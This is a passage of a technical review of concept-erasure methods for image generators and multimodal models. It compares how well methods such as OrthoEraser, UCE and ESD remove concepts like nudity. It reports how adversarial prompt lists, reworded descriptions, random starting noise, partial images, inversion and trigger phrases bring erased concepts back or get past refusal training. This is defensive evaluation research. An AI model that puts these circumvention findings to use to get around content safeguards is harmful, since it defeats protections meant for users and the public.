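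‖Σᵢ Δᵢc‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ (βᵢ·c)(αᵢ·αⱼ)(βⱼ·c)

Only the N terms with i = j remain if the output directions are at right angles to each other, but about N² terms contribute if the directions are similar. If each of 100 edits moves the output for an unlisted concept by 0.1, the total shift is 1 when the movements are all at right angles to each other and 10 when they all point the same way.

Wu, Lu and colleagues trace this interference to the overlap between output directions and to the shared replacement. All the erased celebrities are redirected to "person", but SPEED does not protect the vector for "person", so later edits can change the output that earlier targets depend on. Each edit also affects prompts with a component along "person". In the published examples, earlier methods turned a prompt for Tom Cruise into noise instead of a generic portrait.

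CEASE allows no change to the output for "person". It also computes the dominant output directions of all past edits combined and, when it detects interference, projects the new edit away from them. Avoiding every past direction, instead of only the dominant ones, would gradually use up the output space as well.

Protecting the replacement alone lowered the FID on everyday captions from 107.2 to 48.6. Projecting away from past edits alone lowered it to 59.7, and doing both lowered it to 46.2. Adding one well-chosen vector to the protected list achieved most of the improvement, but it also weakened the erasure, raising recognition of the erased people from 0.3% to 3.5%. For cartoon characters and other specific subjects, recognition of the erased concepts was 11.8% with CEASE and 5.7% with SPEED.

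CEASE's advantage over SPEED depends on the model. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, CEASE left 34.2% of the erased celebrities recognisable, compared with 12.2% for SPEED, and preserved slightly fewer of the celebrities meant to be kept (69.6% against 72.0%). SPEED did not collapse on this model. Its FID on everyday captions was 41.9, and CEASE's was only slightly lower, at 38.2.

Wu, Lu and colleagues describe a 73% reduction in everyday FID for styles "relative to the strongest prior method", by which they mean SPEED. But Sculpting Memory, another earlier method, had a lower FID than CEASE, 42.5 against 50.3, although it damaged the retained styles more. Their measure of interference is also not a reliable way to rank the methods. UCE scored slightly lower than CEASE on everyday captions, although its images were far worse. The measure covers only the value matrices, while UCE changes the keys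 as well.

### Side effects measured by a separate team

Developers of erasure methods usually choose which neighbouring concepts to test them on. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) used a common set of 5,056 prompts, called SEE, to test methods developed by others. The prompts combine 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials, as in "a small red wooden car". The researchers tested UCE, RECE, MACE, SPM, ESD and AdvUnlearn, mainly on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and generated four images per prompt. They used CLIP and three models that answer questions about images to check whether each object was present.

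Erasing "car" should also remove "red car" but leave "bus" intact. After erasure, the checkers still found the target in 23% to 35% of images for prompts that contained it. For concepts that should have survived, they found the requested object in 53% to 68% of images, down from about 92% before erasure. RECE erased the most, and UCE preserved the most. Damage was greatest for concepts close to the target. For example, none of the methods could erase "blue couch" and leave the model able to draw a blue chair.

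General categories were hard to erase. When Saha and colleagues erased "vehicle" and then prompted for cars, buses and their variants, CLIP still classified 92% to 95% of the images as vehicles. The rate remained at roughly 80% or more in eight of the eleven categories. Whether this is a failure depends partly on what the user wants, because the methods were applied to the word "vehicle" and not to "car". But erasing a general term does not reliably remove its members.

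Erasure also moved attributes to the wrong object. The researchers used prompts that paired a target and its attribute with an unrelated object, such as a wooden bench with a bird. The unrelated object acquired the attribute in 35% to 36% of images from the original model and in 52% to 62% after erasure. In one example, the model's attention to "wooden" shifted from the erased bench to the bird, and the image showed a wooden bird.

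For two targets, "couch" and "teddy bear", Saha and colleagues also erased all the variants, either together or one after another. Successive edits removed the target more thoroughly. The researchers measured only how often the target reappeared, so some of the apparent success could be due to the general deterioration that Wu, Lu and colleagues observed.

The benchmark covers objects and simple visible attributes, so it does not measure damage to styles, faces or swimwear. It also includes neither SPEED nor any method based on sparse autoencoders.

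### Limits that more dimensions would not remove

Even with unlimited room for the projection, later layers could turn a protected edit into a visible change. In cross-attention, for example, if the scores for "couch", "blue" and "plant" at one image location are 2, 1 and 1, the softmax converts them into weights of 58%, 21% and 21%. If an edit lowers the score for "couch" to 0, the weights become 16%, 42% and 42%. The keys and values for "blue" and "plant" have not changed, but their influence at that location has doubled. This may be one reason attributes move to other objects after erasure.

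Thresholds cause another problem. Suppose a later unit helps to draw swimwear and is active only when the readings for fabric and bare skin add up to more than 3. Both readings are 2, so the unit is active. An edit that protects fabric but lowers the skin reading to 0.5 switches the unit off. Keeping the unit at its original level would require protecting the sum as well. But if the fabric reading and the sum are both fixed, the skin reading is fixed too, and the edit cannot lower it, however many dimensions are available.

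Another limit is that some concepts have no neuron in the autoencoder's dictionary. The edit generally leaves such a concept in the activation when it is the target. It can also change a harmless concept that has no neuron, because that concept cannot be on the protected list.

Projection can harm a concept missing from the dictionary more than plain suppression does. In the earlier two-dimensional example, plain suppression subtracts (2, 0), and the projected edit that removes the same amount of the target subtracts (2, −1.5). If a harmless concept missing from the dictionary has direction (0.8, −0.6), plain suppression lowers its reading by 1.6, whereas the projected edit lowers it by 2.5. More dimensions would give the edit more ways to avoid the listed concepts, but the missing one would still be unprotected. A larger dictionary might include it, but the edit would then have one more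 vector to protect.

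## Multimodal models and newer architectures

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, all prompt information passes through one text encoder and then the cross-attention layers, so a single edit can cover the whole route. Newer models have several routes from the prompt to the picture, and some accept images as well as text. Shi and colleagues also tested OrthoEraser on FLUX.1 Dev, AltDiffusion and Show-o2.

### FLUX.1 and joint attention

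FLUX.1 has two text encoders. T5, a language model, provides a vector for every token, while CLIP provides one summary vector that rescales and shifts the denoiser's activations. The denoiser is a diffusion transformer without separate cross-attention layers. Text and image tokens go through the same attention layers, an arrangement known as joint attention. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uni-AdaVD*, describe how such a layer computes queries, keys and values separately for image tokens (I) and text tokens (T), then joins the lists:

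Q = [Q_I; Q_T],  K = [K_I; K_T],  V = [V_I; V_T]

Each image location therefore receives a weighted average of values from the text and from the image itself.

Zhou and colleagues, who also developed AdaVD, project the target out of the text values V_T. In their example images, swapping the values of a cat prompt and a dog prompt turned one animal into the other, while swapping the keys changed little.

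A projection at this point leaves the image tokens alone. Suppose it removes a direction d of length one from every text value. What an image location then receives along d is

d·o = Σ_j a_j (d·v_j)

where the sum runs over the image tokens only, and a_j is the attention weight of token j. If 70% of the attention goes to image tokens with an average reading of 2 along d, the location still receives 1.4. The image tokens may have that reading because an earlier, unedited layer passed the concept on, or because the user supplied a picture. An edit to the text values therefore has to start early and cover many layers. It also leaves CLIP's summary vector unchanged, since that vector bypasses attention.

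T5 makes the target direction harder to find. In CLIP's text encoder, each token takes information only from itself and earlier tokens, so meaning accumulates towards the end of the prompt, whereas T5's tokens also take information from later ones. Zhou and colleagues set the value vectors of selected tokens to zero to find which tokens carried a concept. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, zeroing the content words removed Snoopy, and zeroing the end-of-text tokens worked better for nudity. In FLUX, which uses T5, neither reliably removed the target. They therefore average all of T5's tokens for the target phrase and use that average as the target vector.

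Editing the weights is harder still. In some blocks of FLUX, text and image tokens have their own matrices, so a formula like UCE's could change only the text matrices. In the single-stream blocks, the tokens share matrices, so any change to them also alters how the model processes the image. *Z-Erase* (2026), which claims to be the first erasure method for single-stream models, separates the updates for the two kinds of token to keep the model from collapsing. Double Projections avoids the problem by editing FLUX at the embedding layer, before the text and image tokens interact.

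A projection can also act on the denoiser's output. A flow-matching model predicts a velocity, the direction and speed at which the noisy image should change. *Differential Vector Erasure* (Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes removing the part of this velocity that lies along the difference between the target concept and a broader one. For an artist's style, the method compares "a painting by" the artist with "a painting". Editing the velocity affects the concept whichever encoder carried it. But the velocity describes changes to the whole picture, so the edit may remove some changes that a harmless picture also needs.

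Methods that worked on older models can do more damage to newer ones. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) compares its method, CeFlune, with others on Stable Diffusion 3, which also has joint attention. It reports an erasure rate of 97.75% for ConceptPrune and 96.83% for CeFlune, but ConceptPrune's CLIP score was about 15.2, compared with 24.83 for CeFlune and 25.37 for the unedited model. The unedited model already had an erasure rate of 31.42%, so the rates after editing overstate the effect of the editing.

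### AltDiffusion and the language of the prompt

AltDiffusion follows the general design of Stable Diffusion but has a multilingual text encoder. A projection could still go in the encoder or the cross-attention layers. However, researchers usually look for the target with English prompts. If the encoder's directions for "naked" and its French equivalent have a cosine similarity of 0.8, projecting out the English direction leaves the French vector with 60% of its length. A sensitive neuron chosen on English text may also fail to activate on French text, in which case OrthoEraser subtracts nothing. Similarly, a list of protected neurons compiled from English text may omit neurons that matter for other languages.

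Shi and colleagues do not report results by language. A simple test would be to translate the same prompts, apply an edit fitted only to English, and count detections in each language.

### OrthoEraser's results on the three models

OrthoEraser reduced nudity detections by 213 on FLUX.1 Dev, 183 on AltDiffusion and 76 on Show-o2, while lowering the CLIP score by only 0.02 to 0.03. Shi and colleagues conclude that the method is "architecture-agnostic".

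The paper gives no starting totals for these models, so it is hard to tell from the reductions how much nudity remained. A reduction of 213 would remove 93% of 230 detections but only 33% of 646, the starting total for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The reductions show only that each unedited model produced at least as many detections as the edit removed.

The total for Show-o2 might have fallen only slightly because it was low to begin with. In *EAR*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) noticed that Janus-Pro, another model that both interprets and generates images, did not seem to recognize niche terms that produce explicit pictures in Stable Diffusion. It responded to many such prompts with nearly the same image, a blue sky above a dark silhouette. Prompts collected from Stable Diffusion's users may therefore be a weak test of such models.

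Shi and colleagues also do not state where they placed the projection in each model. The only autoencoder they describe fits the vectors of CLIP's text encoder. If they used the same design on FLUX's CLIP encoder, the edit changed only the summary vector, and T5's token vectors reached the denoiser unchanged. A large reduction would then be surprising, so the location matters for interpreting the result.

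The experiment also does not compare the projected edit with plain suppression on any of the three models. It supports the narrower claim that some version of the edit lowers nudity counts in models with quite different designs.

### Models that also interpret images

Show-o2 uses a single language model to process the prompt and any input image together, then passes the result either to an output network that writes text or to another that generates an image by flow matching. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) describes Janus, another unified model, as having separate visual encoders for understanding and generation but a single shared transformer.

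A projection in the shared network could act at the text positions, the image positions or both. Acting only at the text positions does not remove a concept that enters through a photograph. Acting at both could stop the model from recognising the concept as well as drawing it. A projection in the image-generating output network would leave recognition largely intact. A developer may want this because a model that moderates photographs has to recognise nudity even if it should never generate it.

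Fan and colleagues erased concepts from Janus-Pro by fine-tuning five layers of its shared network. Janus-Pro is autoregressive, meaning it generates an image as a sequence of tokens, each predicted from the ones before. They first adapted ESD by training on randomly chosen patches of the image. This damaged the images, and an edit aimed at "nudity" did not affect prompts containing "naked". Their own method sums the error over a window of neighbouring patches and skips windows where the target and its replacement hardly differ.

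| Concept erased | Images with the concept, before | After | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 57.7% | 24.8% | 25.37 | 50.42 |
| Church | 100% | 11% | 25.37 | 29.63 |
| Van Gogh's style | 100% | 8% | 25.37 | 32.33 |

Erasing nudity doubled the FID, and 382 of 1,539 prompts still produced it. Fan and colleagues cite steady CLIP scores as evidence that the images still fit their captions. But the score was 0.14 before erasure and 0.15 after it, far below the 0.31 that other teams report for Stable Diffusion, so this version of the score probably could not detect damage.

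*Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (2026) also found that simple fine-tuning makes errors accumulate during generation. In the paper's examples, restricting the changes to selected routes through the network preserved the background. Neither method uses orthogonal projection.

### Drawing, recognising and describing

No test in this literature directly shows whether a unified model that no longer generates images of a concept can still recognise and describe it. Fan and colleagues changed layers that Janus-Pro also needs to answer questions about images, but measured only image generation. Shi and colleagues also report no recognition test for Show-o2.

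There is good evidence that a multimodal model can reproduce an image from memory more accurately than it can describe it. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-5 to reproduce nine famous film posters from memory, and separately to describe them in words. The images failed about 6% of the requirements for an accurate poster, and the descriptions failed 45%.

In a more controlled experiment, they trained Janus-Pro and a smaller model, Harmon, to draw 600 invented people from their names. Both models learned to draw the right hair, eyes and accessories, but did little better than chance when asked about these features in writing. Training changed only the shared language network, so storing a concept in shared weights does not make it equally available for drawing and for description. However, the models had never seen written descriptions of these people, whereas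 a model trained on the web has seen nudity in both words and pictures.

Aerni and colleagues then tested a safeguard. They taught Janus-Pro to associate images of feet with the odd phrase "secondary balance units", and trained it to refuse requests for feet. It refused 89% of ordinary requests but only 24% of those that used the phrase. When they forced it to begin an image, it could still draw feet. Refusal training is not concept erasure, and the researchers had created the loophole themselves, but the experiment shows that a safeguard tied to particular words can leave a model able to draw what it was trained to refuse.

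Vision-language models, which answer questions about images but do not generate them, provide the most direct measurements of recognition after unlearning. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compares nine methods. After one of them, RMU, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 2.48 on questions that showed the target and 83.91 on text-only questions about it, so it no longer recognised the target but could still answer questions about it from text. *Erase Persona, Forget Lore* (2026) found that current methods carry the opposite risk for copyrighted characters, because they probably remove the textual associations and leave the visual concept.

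Some evidence suggests that unlearning transfers between text and images. *MLLMEraser* (2025) cites a study in which unlearning on text alone substantially reduced successful attacks on vision-language models. *CUSE* (2026) appears to cite the same study, but adds that such unlearning does not guarantee consistent forgetting across text and images. *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested models that had learned a fact from either descriptions or images. When the researchers removed the fact in the other form, the forgetting did not transfer equally.

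### Projection and sparse autoencoders in vision-language models

*Null-Space-Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) applies the null-space idea to the part of the model that processes images. It confines the weight change to the directions in which the features of retained images have the smallest components, whereas SPEED uses only directions in which the retained text vectors have no component. The protection is therefore approximate.

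Training moves the target's image vectors away from their original values and towards the average for retained images. Pushing them away without such a destination could damage other concepts. The language model stays frozen because the model should still answer questions that name a person, even though it should no longer identify that person in a photograph.

Wang, Niu and colleagues report a good balance between forgetting and retention on three benchmarks, including MLLMU-Bench, whose scores may not carry over to other tests. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* found that MANU, a newer method, beats the older GADiff on MLLMU-Bench but not on the paper's own benchmark. Even with GADiff, one of the two strongest methods on that benchmark, LLaVA scored 48.49 and Qwen 56.7 on classifying retained concepts.

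Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can also be applied to image representations. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) adds one after CLIP's image encoder in LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. To insert or suppress a concept in the answers, the method sets one SAE neuron to a chosen value at every image token and decodes the result. The language model is unchanged, so its text-only knowledge of the concept remains. Unlike OrthoEraser's edit, this one also introduces the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

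*CUSE* describes SAUCE, another method that uses sparse autoencoders to remove selected concepts from vision-language models. Neither experiment tests the protection of coupled neurons.

### Whether words and pictures share directions

A projection fitted to text would also remove the visual version of a concept if both versions lay along the same direction. CLIP does not guarantee this inside its encoders, because the text and image encoders are separate networks whose outputs are compared only at the end. A direction from the text encoder's tenth layer may therefore have no counterpart in the image encoder.

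In a model such as LLaVA, text and image tokens pass through the same layers, so a neuron's responses to the two can be compared. Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, examined the first 5,000 of 131,072 SAE neurons at layer 24 of LLaVA-NeXT. For each neuron, another model described what the five images that activated it most strongly had in common, then did the same for the top five texts. Lanza and colleagues counted a neuron as multimodal if the two descriptions were similar enough. They found 2,291 textual neurons, 470 visual and 132 multimodal.

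By this count, fewer than 5% of the labelled neurons represent one concept in both forms. The count depends heavily on the similarity threshold, with 223 neurons passing at 0.7, 132 at 0.8 and 23 at 0.9. The method could also overstate agreement, because the describing model received each image with its question and answer, and each text with its image. On the other hand, separate textual and visual neurons for "dog" could have overlapping dictionary vectors, and Lanza and colleagues did not measure the angles between them.

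Aerni and colleagues cite similar evidence from a 2025 study by Papadimitriou and colleagues, which found that vision-language models encode concepts differently for text and images even within a shared space, with particular features linking the two.

If the text and image directions for nudity overlapped only partly, removing one would not erase the other. With a cosine of 0.5 between them, removing the text direction leaves the image vector with 87% of its length. An edit that covers both has to remove two directions and protect harmless neighbours of each, which uses up dimensions faster than removing one.

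Erasure experiments also suggest that text and images provide different information. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a text probe and an image probe to detect harmful concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Without the image probe, the method did poorly on self-harm and hate, which prompts often express indirectly. Without the text probe, it did worse on illegal acts and harassment. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) used text and images together to erase "gun" and preserved the related concept "camera" better than the methods it was compared with.

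An image input can therefore probably supply a concept that the edited text path blocks, although Shi and colleagues do not test this for OrthoEraser. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) cites evidence that altering an image can recover information that a vision-language model seemed to have forgotten. For image generators, *M-ErasureBench* (2025) introduces a benchmark with several kinds of input because the earlier EraseBench covers only text prompts.

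### Video

Shi and colleagues leave video and 3D generation for future work. They expect a video version would need to track the concept through the layers that connect frames, or the result might flicker. An edit confined to the text encoder would be the same for every frame, so it should cause less flicker than an edit inside the denoiser that applies only when a measured value crosses a threshold.

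Zhou and colleagues tested their value projection on text-to-video models and reported strong erasure and good preservation of other content. These results are evidence that projection can work for video, but not that OrthoEraser's version would, because Zhou's method does not protect coupled neurons.

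## Whether other prompts and starting noise bring the concept back

After a method has erased "church" from an image generator, the prompt "a church" may produce a house or a landscape. The edit may have only redirected the word "church", leaving the denoiser able to draw churches, or the denoiser may have lost that ability. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) call the redirection guidance-based avoidance and the loss destruction-based removal. Ordinary prompts aren't enough to distinguish the two. A diffusion model draws something coherent even from a random string of letters, so a coherent picture without a church doesn't show that the model can no longer draw one.

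If rewording the prompt or changing the starting noise brings the concept back without further training, the model kept its ability to generate it after the edit. Otherwise, the ability may be gone, or the tests may have missed it.

Lu and colleagues put seven edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 through the same tests, with ten objects and three artistic styles as targets. Besides UCE and RECE, they tested two versions of ESD: ESD-x fine-tunes only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u fine-tunes the denoiser more broadly. Gradient ascent trains the denoiser to become worse at drawing the target. Task Vector trains a copy to become better at it, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. STEREO looks for inputs that bring the concept back and fine-tunes the model against them. These are the shares of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept, with unrelated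 concepts in the last column:

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Text input sought against this model | Extra noise while denoising | Image begun by the unedited model | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 21.9% | 42.7% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 30.7% | 37.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 13.0% | 36.5% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 27.7% | 32.5% | 70.4% |
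| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 11.0% | 2.4% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 52.2% |

All seven methods look successful with ordinary prompts, but their results differ sharply in the other tests, and the methods that best resist the erased concept's return also do the most harm to unrelated concepts. In a related test, the classifier recognised about 78% of the unedited model's images of these unrelated concepts, so gradient ascent and STEREO seem to have reduced the model's ability to draw them by about a third. General damage cannot explain all of their resistance, because after gradient ascent the model still drew half of the unrelated concepts recognisably but almost never the erased one.

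Lu and colleagues also examined what each model generated in place of the target as the edit grew stronger. Gradient ascent and Task Vector tended to converge on one neighbouring concept, while the two versions of ESD produced more varied images. Lu and colleagues interpret this as further support for their distinction, but the evidence is weak because redirecting the target to a fixed substitute, as UCE does, can produce equally consistent images.

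### Other wording

Shi and colleagues tested OrthoEraser on the two fixed lists of adversarial prompts, P4D and Ring-A-Bell. These are the attack success rates for nudity:

| Method | P4D | Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 98.7% | 83.1% |
| UCE | 80.2% | 33.1% |
| RECE | 64.7% | 13.4% |
| ESD | 63.3% | 69.7% |
| SNCE | 42.6% | 6.3% |
| OrthoEraser | 34.6% | 2.7% |

In the text of their paper, Shi and colleagues swap the two starting rates. OrthoEraser has the lowest rate on both lists. If the lists have the same lengths as in He and colleagues' tests, 151 and 79 prompts, its lead over SNCE is about twelve prompts on P4D and three on Ring-A-Bell.

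The ranking of the other methods depends on the list of prompts. ESD blocks more of the P4D prompts than UCE does, but twice as many Ring-A-Bell prompts succeed against ESD as against UCE. Results on a single list therefore do not measure resistance to unusual wording in general.

Researchers compile lists of adversarial prompts from those that worked, or seemed likely to work, against the models existing at the time. A new defence may happen to close the gaps these prompts exploit but have others that nobody has looked for. OrthoEraser would be vulnerable to prompts that evoke nudity without making a sensitive neuron fire, and nobody chose the P4D or Ring-A-Bell prompts for that property.

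On the fixed Ring-A-Bell list, the erased concept comes back well under half as often with RECE as with UCE. The gap was much smaller when Lu and colleagues searched for text inputs against each edited model separately, with the concept coming back in 58.2% of images for RECE and 71.2% for UCE. The comparison is only suggestive, because the Ring-A-Bell list concerns nudity and Lu and colleagues erased objects and styles.

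Tests aimed at a particular model can also miss weaknesses. A different search by Lu and colleagues recovered the concept in only 7.2% of RECE's images, which alone would have made RECE look fairly safe. The success rate of any search is therefore a lower bound on what some input could achieve. OrthoEraser's 34.6% is also a lower bound, since it comes from prompts that nobody had adapted to it.

Erased concepts can also return when a prompt describes them in ordinary words. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Concept is More Than a Word* that most methods erase a keyword, which is only one point in the region of text vectors that evoke the concept. "Barack Obama" and "the first Black U.S. president" refer to the same person, but an edit fitted to the name may not cover the description. When they added random noise to a prompt's text vectors, an image model still drew the concept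 with high probability. An edit that changes the model's response at one point may therefore leave its response unchanged in much of the surrounding region.

Pham and colleagues propose erasing the target in many varied contexts. For example, they train the model to treat "Barack Obama waving" as "a man waving", rather than "Barack Obama" as "a man". For methods that rewrite cross-attention, erasing whole phrases would also damage "waving", so they blend the name's token vectors with vectors from the contexts. They report that the change made several existing methods erase more thoroughly, preserve other concepts better and resist Ring-A-Bell better.

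The contexts in their examples still contain the target's name. Training on "Henry Cavill waving" covers more scenes, but it does not directly train the model to recognise a description that omits the name. Any protection against such descriptions would have to come from the similarity of their text vectors to those of the training prompts.

OrthoEraser identifies sensitive neurons using a set of prompts instead of a single keyword. If that set contains no indirect descriptions of nudity, OrthoEraser may miss the neurons that respond to them.

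### Other starting noise

A prompt's text vectors don't depend on the starting noise, but the queries in cross-attention do, because they are computed from the noisy image. A small trace of the target concept in the text vectors may therefore have no effect with one starting noise and shape the whole picture with another.

Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, measured how often this happens without any deliberate search. They took 200 nudity prompts and generated one image from each with the benchmark's fixed starting noise, then twenty more with other random noise. They also singled out the prompts that had passed the fixed-noise test and counted how often nudity appeared in their other images:

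| Method | Nudity with the fixed noise | Nudity over twenty random noises | Nudity over the random noises, prompts that had passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 84.5% | 85.2% | 70% |
| FMN | 76.0% | 81.1% | 55% |
| SAFREE | 41.0% | 35.9% | 31% |
| UCE | 35.5% | 33.5% | 25% |
| MACE | 30.5% | 30.9% | 22% |
| ESD | 14.0% | 12.8% | 7% |
| ACE | 14.0% | 12.3% | 4% |
| SalUn | 2.0% | 2.2% | 1% |

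Komaei Koma and colleagues call this probabilistic forgetting and stress that re-emergence reaches 55%. That rate is for FMN, which had hardly erased nudity to begin with. The rates for methods that worked reasonably well are lower but still far from negligible. Human raters judged 2,000 images per method and agreed closely with the automatic detector.

The overall failure rates in the first two columns are nearly the same, so one image per prompt gives a fair estimate of the average if there are enough prompts. But a single image is weak evidence about any particular prompt. For ESD, the figures imply that prompts that had passed produced nudity in 7% of their other images, and prompts that had failed produced it in roughly half. Passing once is evidence that a prompt is safer, but the prompt can still produce nudity. If every new image from a prompt had an independent 4% chance of showing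 nudity, the chance of at least one such image in twenty would be 56%.

NudeNet still detected five body parts after OrthoEraser's edit. If Shi and colleagues generated one image per prompt, as in the protocol they followed, twenty images per prompt would give about 100 detections at a similar rate, probably from more prompts than the original five detections.

SAFREE is the tested method most like OrthoEraser. It moves a prompt's text vectors away from a subspace associated with unsafe concepts, suppresses related features during denoising, and leaves the weights unchanged. With SAFREE, nudity appeared in 31% of the other images from prompts that had passed. Projecting text vectors therefore does not by itself make erasure reliable across starting noise. OrthoEraser's rate could differ, because it acts inside the encoder, uses neurons to choose its direction, and protects a different set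 of features.

SalUn's 1% looks excellent, but its images fit their captions worst. On prompts rewritten to be harmless, its CLIP score was 0.200, compared with 0.247 for the unedited model and 0.221 for ESD. Here too, resistance to noise seems to come with worse performance on harmless prompts.

Komaei Koma and colleagues attribute the concept's return to how erased models are trained. Most fine-tuning methods draw starting noise at random, and much of it stops producing the target after a few updates, so further updates on that noise teach the model little. They give more weight to noise that still produces the target. Re-emergence fell from 7% to 2% for ESD, from 4% to 0.5% for ACE, from 25% to 10% for EAP and from 12% to 6% for RECELER. The effect on other images varied. With ACE, for example, images matched harmless captions better but scored slightly worse on FID. OrthoEraser has no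 training to reweight once its autoencoder is trained, but Shi and colleagues could use several starting noises per prompt to choose its neurons and edit strength.

Lu and colleagues instead added noise after every denoising step. They kept the most target-like image from several attempts, so their rates are higher than the chance of the concept appearing in a single image. Standard samplers that add a moderate amount of noise brought the concept back in 13%–20% of images for UCE and the two versions of ESD. Extra noise raised the range to 22%–31%. For "church", extra noise sometimes brought the concept back in models where both searches for text inputs had failed, so a model can pass tests that change only the text input and still retain the concept.

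### An image as a guide

A partly denoised image gives the model a stronger hint than any prompt. Lu and colleagues had the unedited model do the first tenth of the denoising and an edited model do the rest. With UCE, the target concept appeared in 42.7% of the finished images, and in 62.1% when the unedited model did the first fifth. With gradient ascent, the rates were 1.1% and 3.2%.

STEREO had resisted the text searches well, but its rate rose from 3.2% to 21.2%. One explanation is that its edit acts mainly on the early steps, which set the layout. Once the outline of a church is in place, the later steps may fill in the masonry from knowledge the edit did not affect.

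In another test, the researchers cut a piece out of a picture of the target and had each edited model fill the gap. The CLIP score inside the gap was 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 for UCE, 25.9 for Task Vector and 22.7 for STEREO. A classifier still recognised the target in 62% to 69% of the edited models' results, compared with 78% for the unedited model, but this is a weak measure of erasure because the classifier judged the whole picture and the researchers had supplied most of it. Task Vector filled the gap in Van Gogh's *Starry Night* recognisably, even though text inputs had rarely recovered its targets.

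In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) applied inversion to images of erased concepts. For each image, they calculated a starting noise from which the edited model, given the image's caption, would generate that image again. They tested nine erasure methods on nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench (a fish), though not every method on every concept.

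The edited models regenerated the pictures about as well as the unedited one. Rusanovsky and colleagues measured the match by PSNR, which is higher when two images are closer. For nudity, PSNR was 34.21 decibels with the unedited model and between 34.05 and 34.32 with the edited ones. A PSNR of 34 decibels means a typical error of about 2% of the full brightness range. For churches, PSNR was 28.71 decibels with the unedited model and between 28.71 and 28.76 with the edited ones. A detector found nudity in every regenerated picture in the nudity test.

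They could also produce the same picture from at least ten clearly different starting noises, though at somewhat lower quality. They concluded that current methods had not truly erased the concepts and that full erasure may be intractable.

### What regenerating a picture proves

One objection is that the researchers supplied the picture through the starting noise. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, this noise consists of 16,384 numbers, as many as the compressed version of the finished image. Noise calculated from a picture could therefore carry all the information the decoder needs to reproduce it, and the denoiser might only have to unpack that information. A model that had never seen a church might be able to reproduce a picture of one this way.

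Rusanovsky and colleagues included three relevant comparisons. The comparison with the unedited model shows that erasure made almost no difference to the result, so the edited models had not partly lost the concepts in any way this test could detect. This does not show whether they retain the concepts, because the results would also be the same if any competent image model could pass the test.

Rusanovsky and colleagues asked whether pictures of the erased concept required less likely starting noise than everyday photographs, which served as a reference. In the unedited model, the starting noise for parachutes was 2.17 times as far from typical noise as that for the reference photographs. In the edited models, it was 1.77 to 2.43 times as far. The unedited model's ratio shows that most of the difference comes from the kind of picture rather than from forgetting.

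There is a further problem with likelihood as a measure. For k random numbers with a standard normal distribution, the negative log-likelihood of a starting noise z is

−log p(z) = (k/2) log 2π + ‖z‖²/2

The likelihood of a starting noise z depends only on its length. A noise that contains a faint outline of the picture has the same likelihood as a noise of equal length without any pattern. Rusanovsky and colleagues show that the most likely starting point, a vector of zeros, produces a poor image. A reasonable likelihood therefore doesn't mean that a user would ever draw such a noise by chance. Komaei Koma and colleagues test this directly with random draws.

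The scrambled picture is the most useful of the three comparisons. Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a picture of a church into small patches, shuffled them and tried to regenerate the result with a model from which "church" had been erased. The PSNR was about 15 decibels, a typical error of 18%, compared with 26.3 decibels and 5% for the intact picture. The starting noise was also much less plausible, with a negative log-likelihood of about 23,890, compared with 23,050 for the intact picture. Random noise averages about 23,250 and rarely differs from that by more than 200.

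So the model does not reproduce every arrangement of pixels equally well, which answers the most extreme form of the objection. But the comparison uses only one picture, and it only distinguishes natural images from unnatural ones. The difference could arise even if the model retained only general information about edges, surfaces and lighting, and none about churches.

The decisive control would be a model trained without the concept. If it regenerated pictures of churches as accurately as the edited models do, successful inversion would not be evidence of memory. Rusanovsky and colleagues did not test such a model, presumably because training one is expensive. A cheaper check would be to invert pictures of an object that the unedited model cannot draw from any description, such as a product designed after the model was trained. Regenerating those pictures accurately would support the objection.

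Lu and colleagues' test with partly finished images is less open to this criticism. They gave every edited model the same kind of start, yet the target appeared in 1.1% of the results with one method and 42.7% with another. The start alone can't explain that difference, so the edited models must have contributed something. The target's return under random noise is stronger evidence, because those tests supplied no picture. It is reasonable to conclude from both sets of tests that UCE and ESD leave much of the model's ability to depict the target intact. The inversion results are consistent with this but add little support.

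### What follows for an edit to the text encoder

The dispute over inversion matters less for OrthoEraser than for most methods because OrthoEraser leaves the denoiser unchanged. Given the original text vectors, the denoiser would generate nudity exactly as before. In Lu and colleagues' terms, OrthoEraser is an avoidance method by design, and its results on ordinary or adversarial prompts measure how well it keeps the concept from reaching the denoiser through the text vectors.

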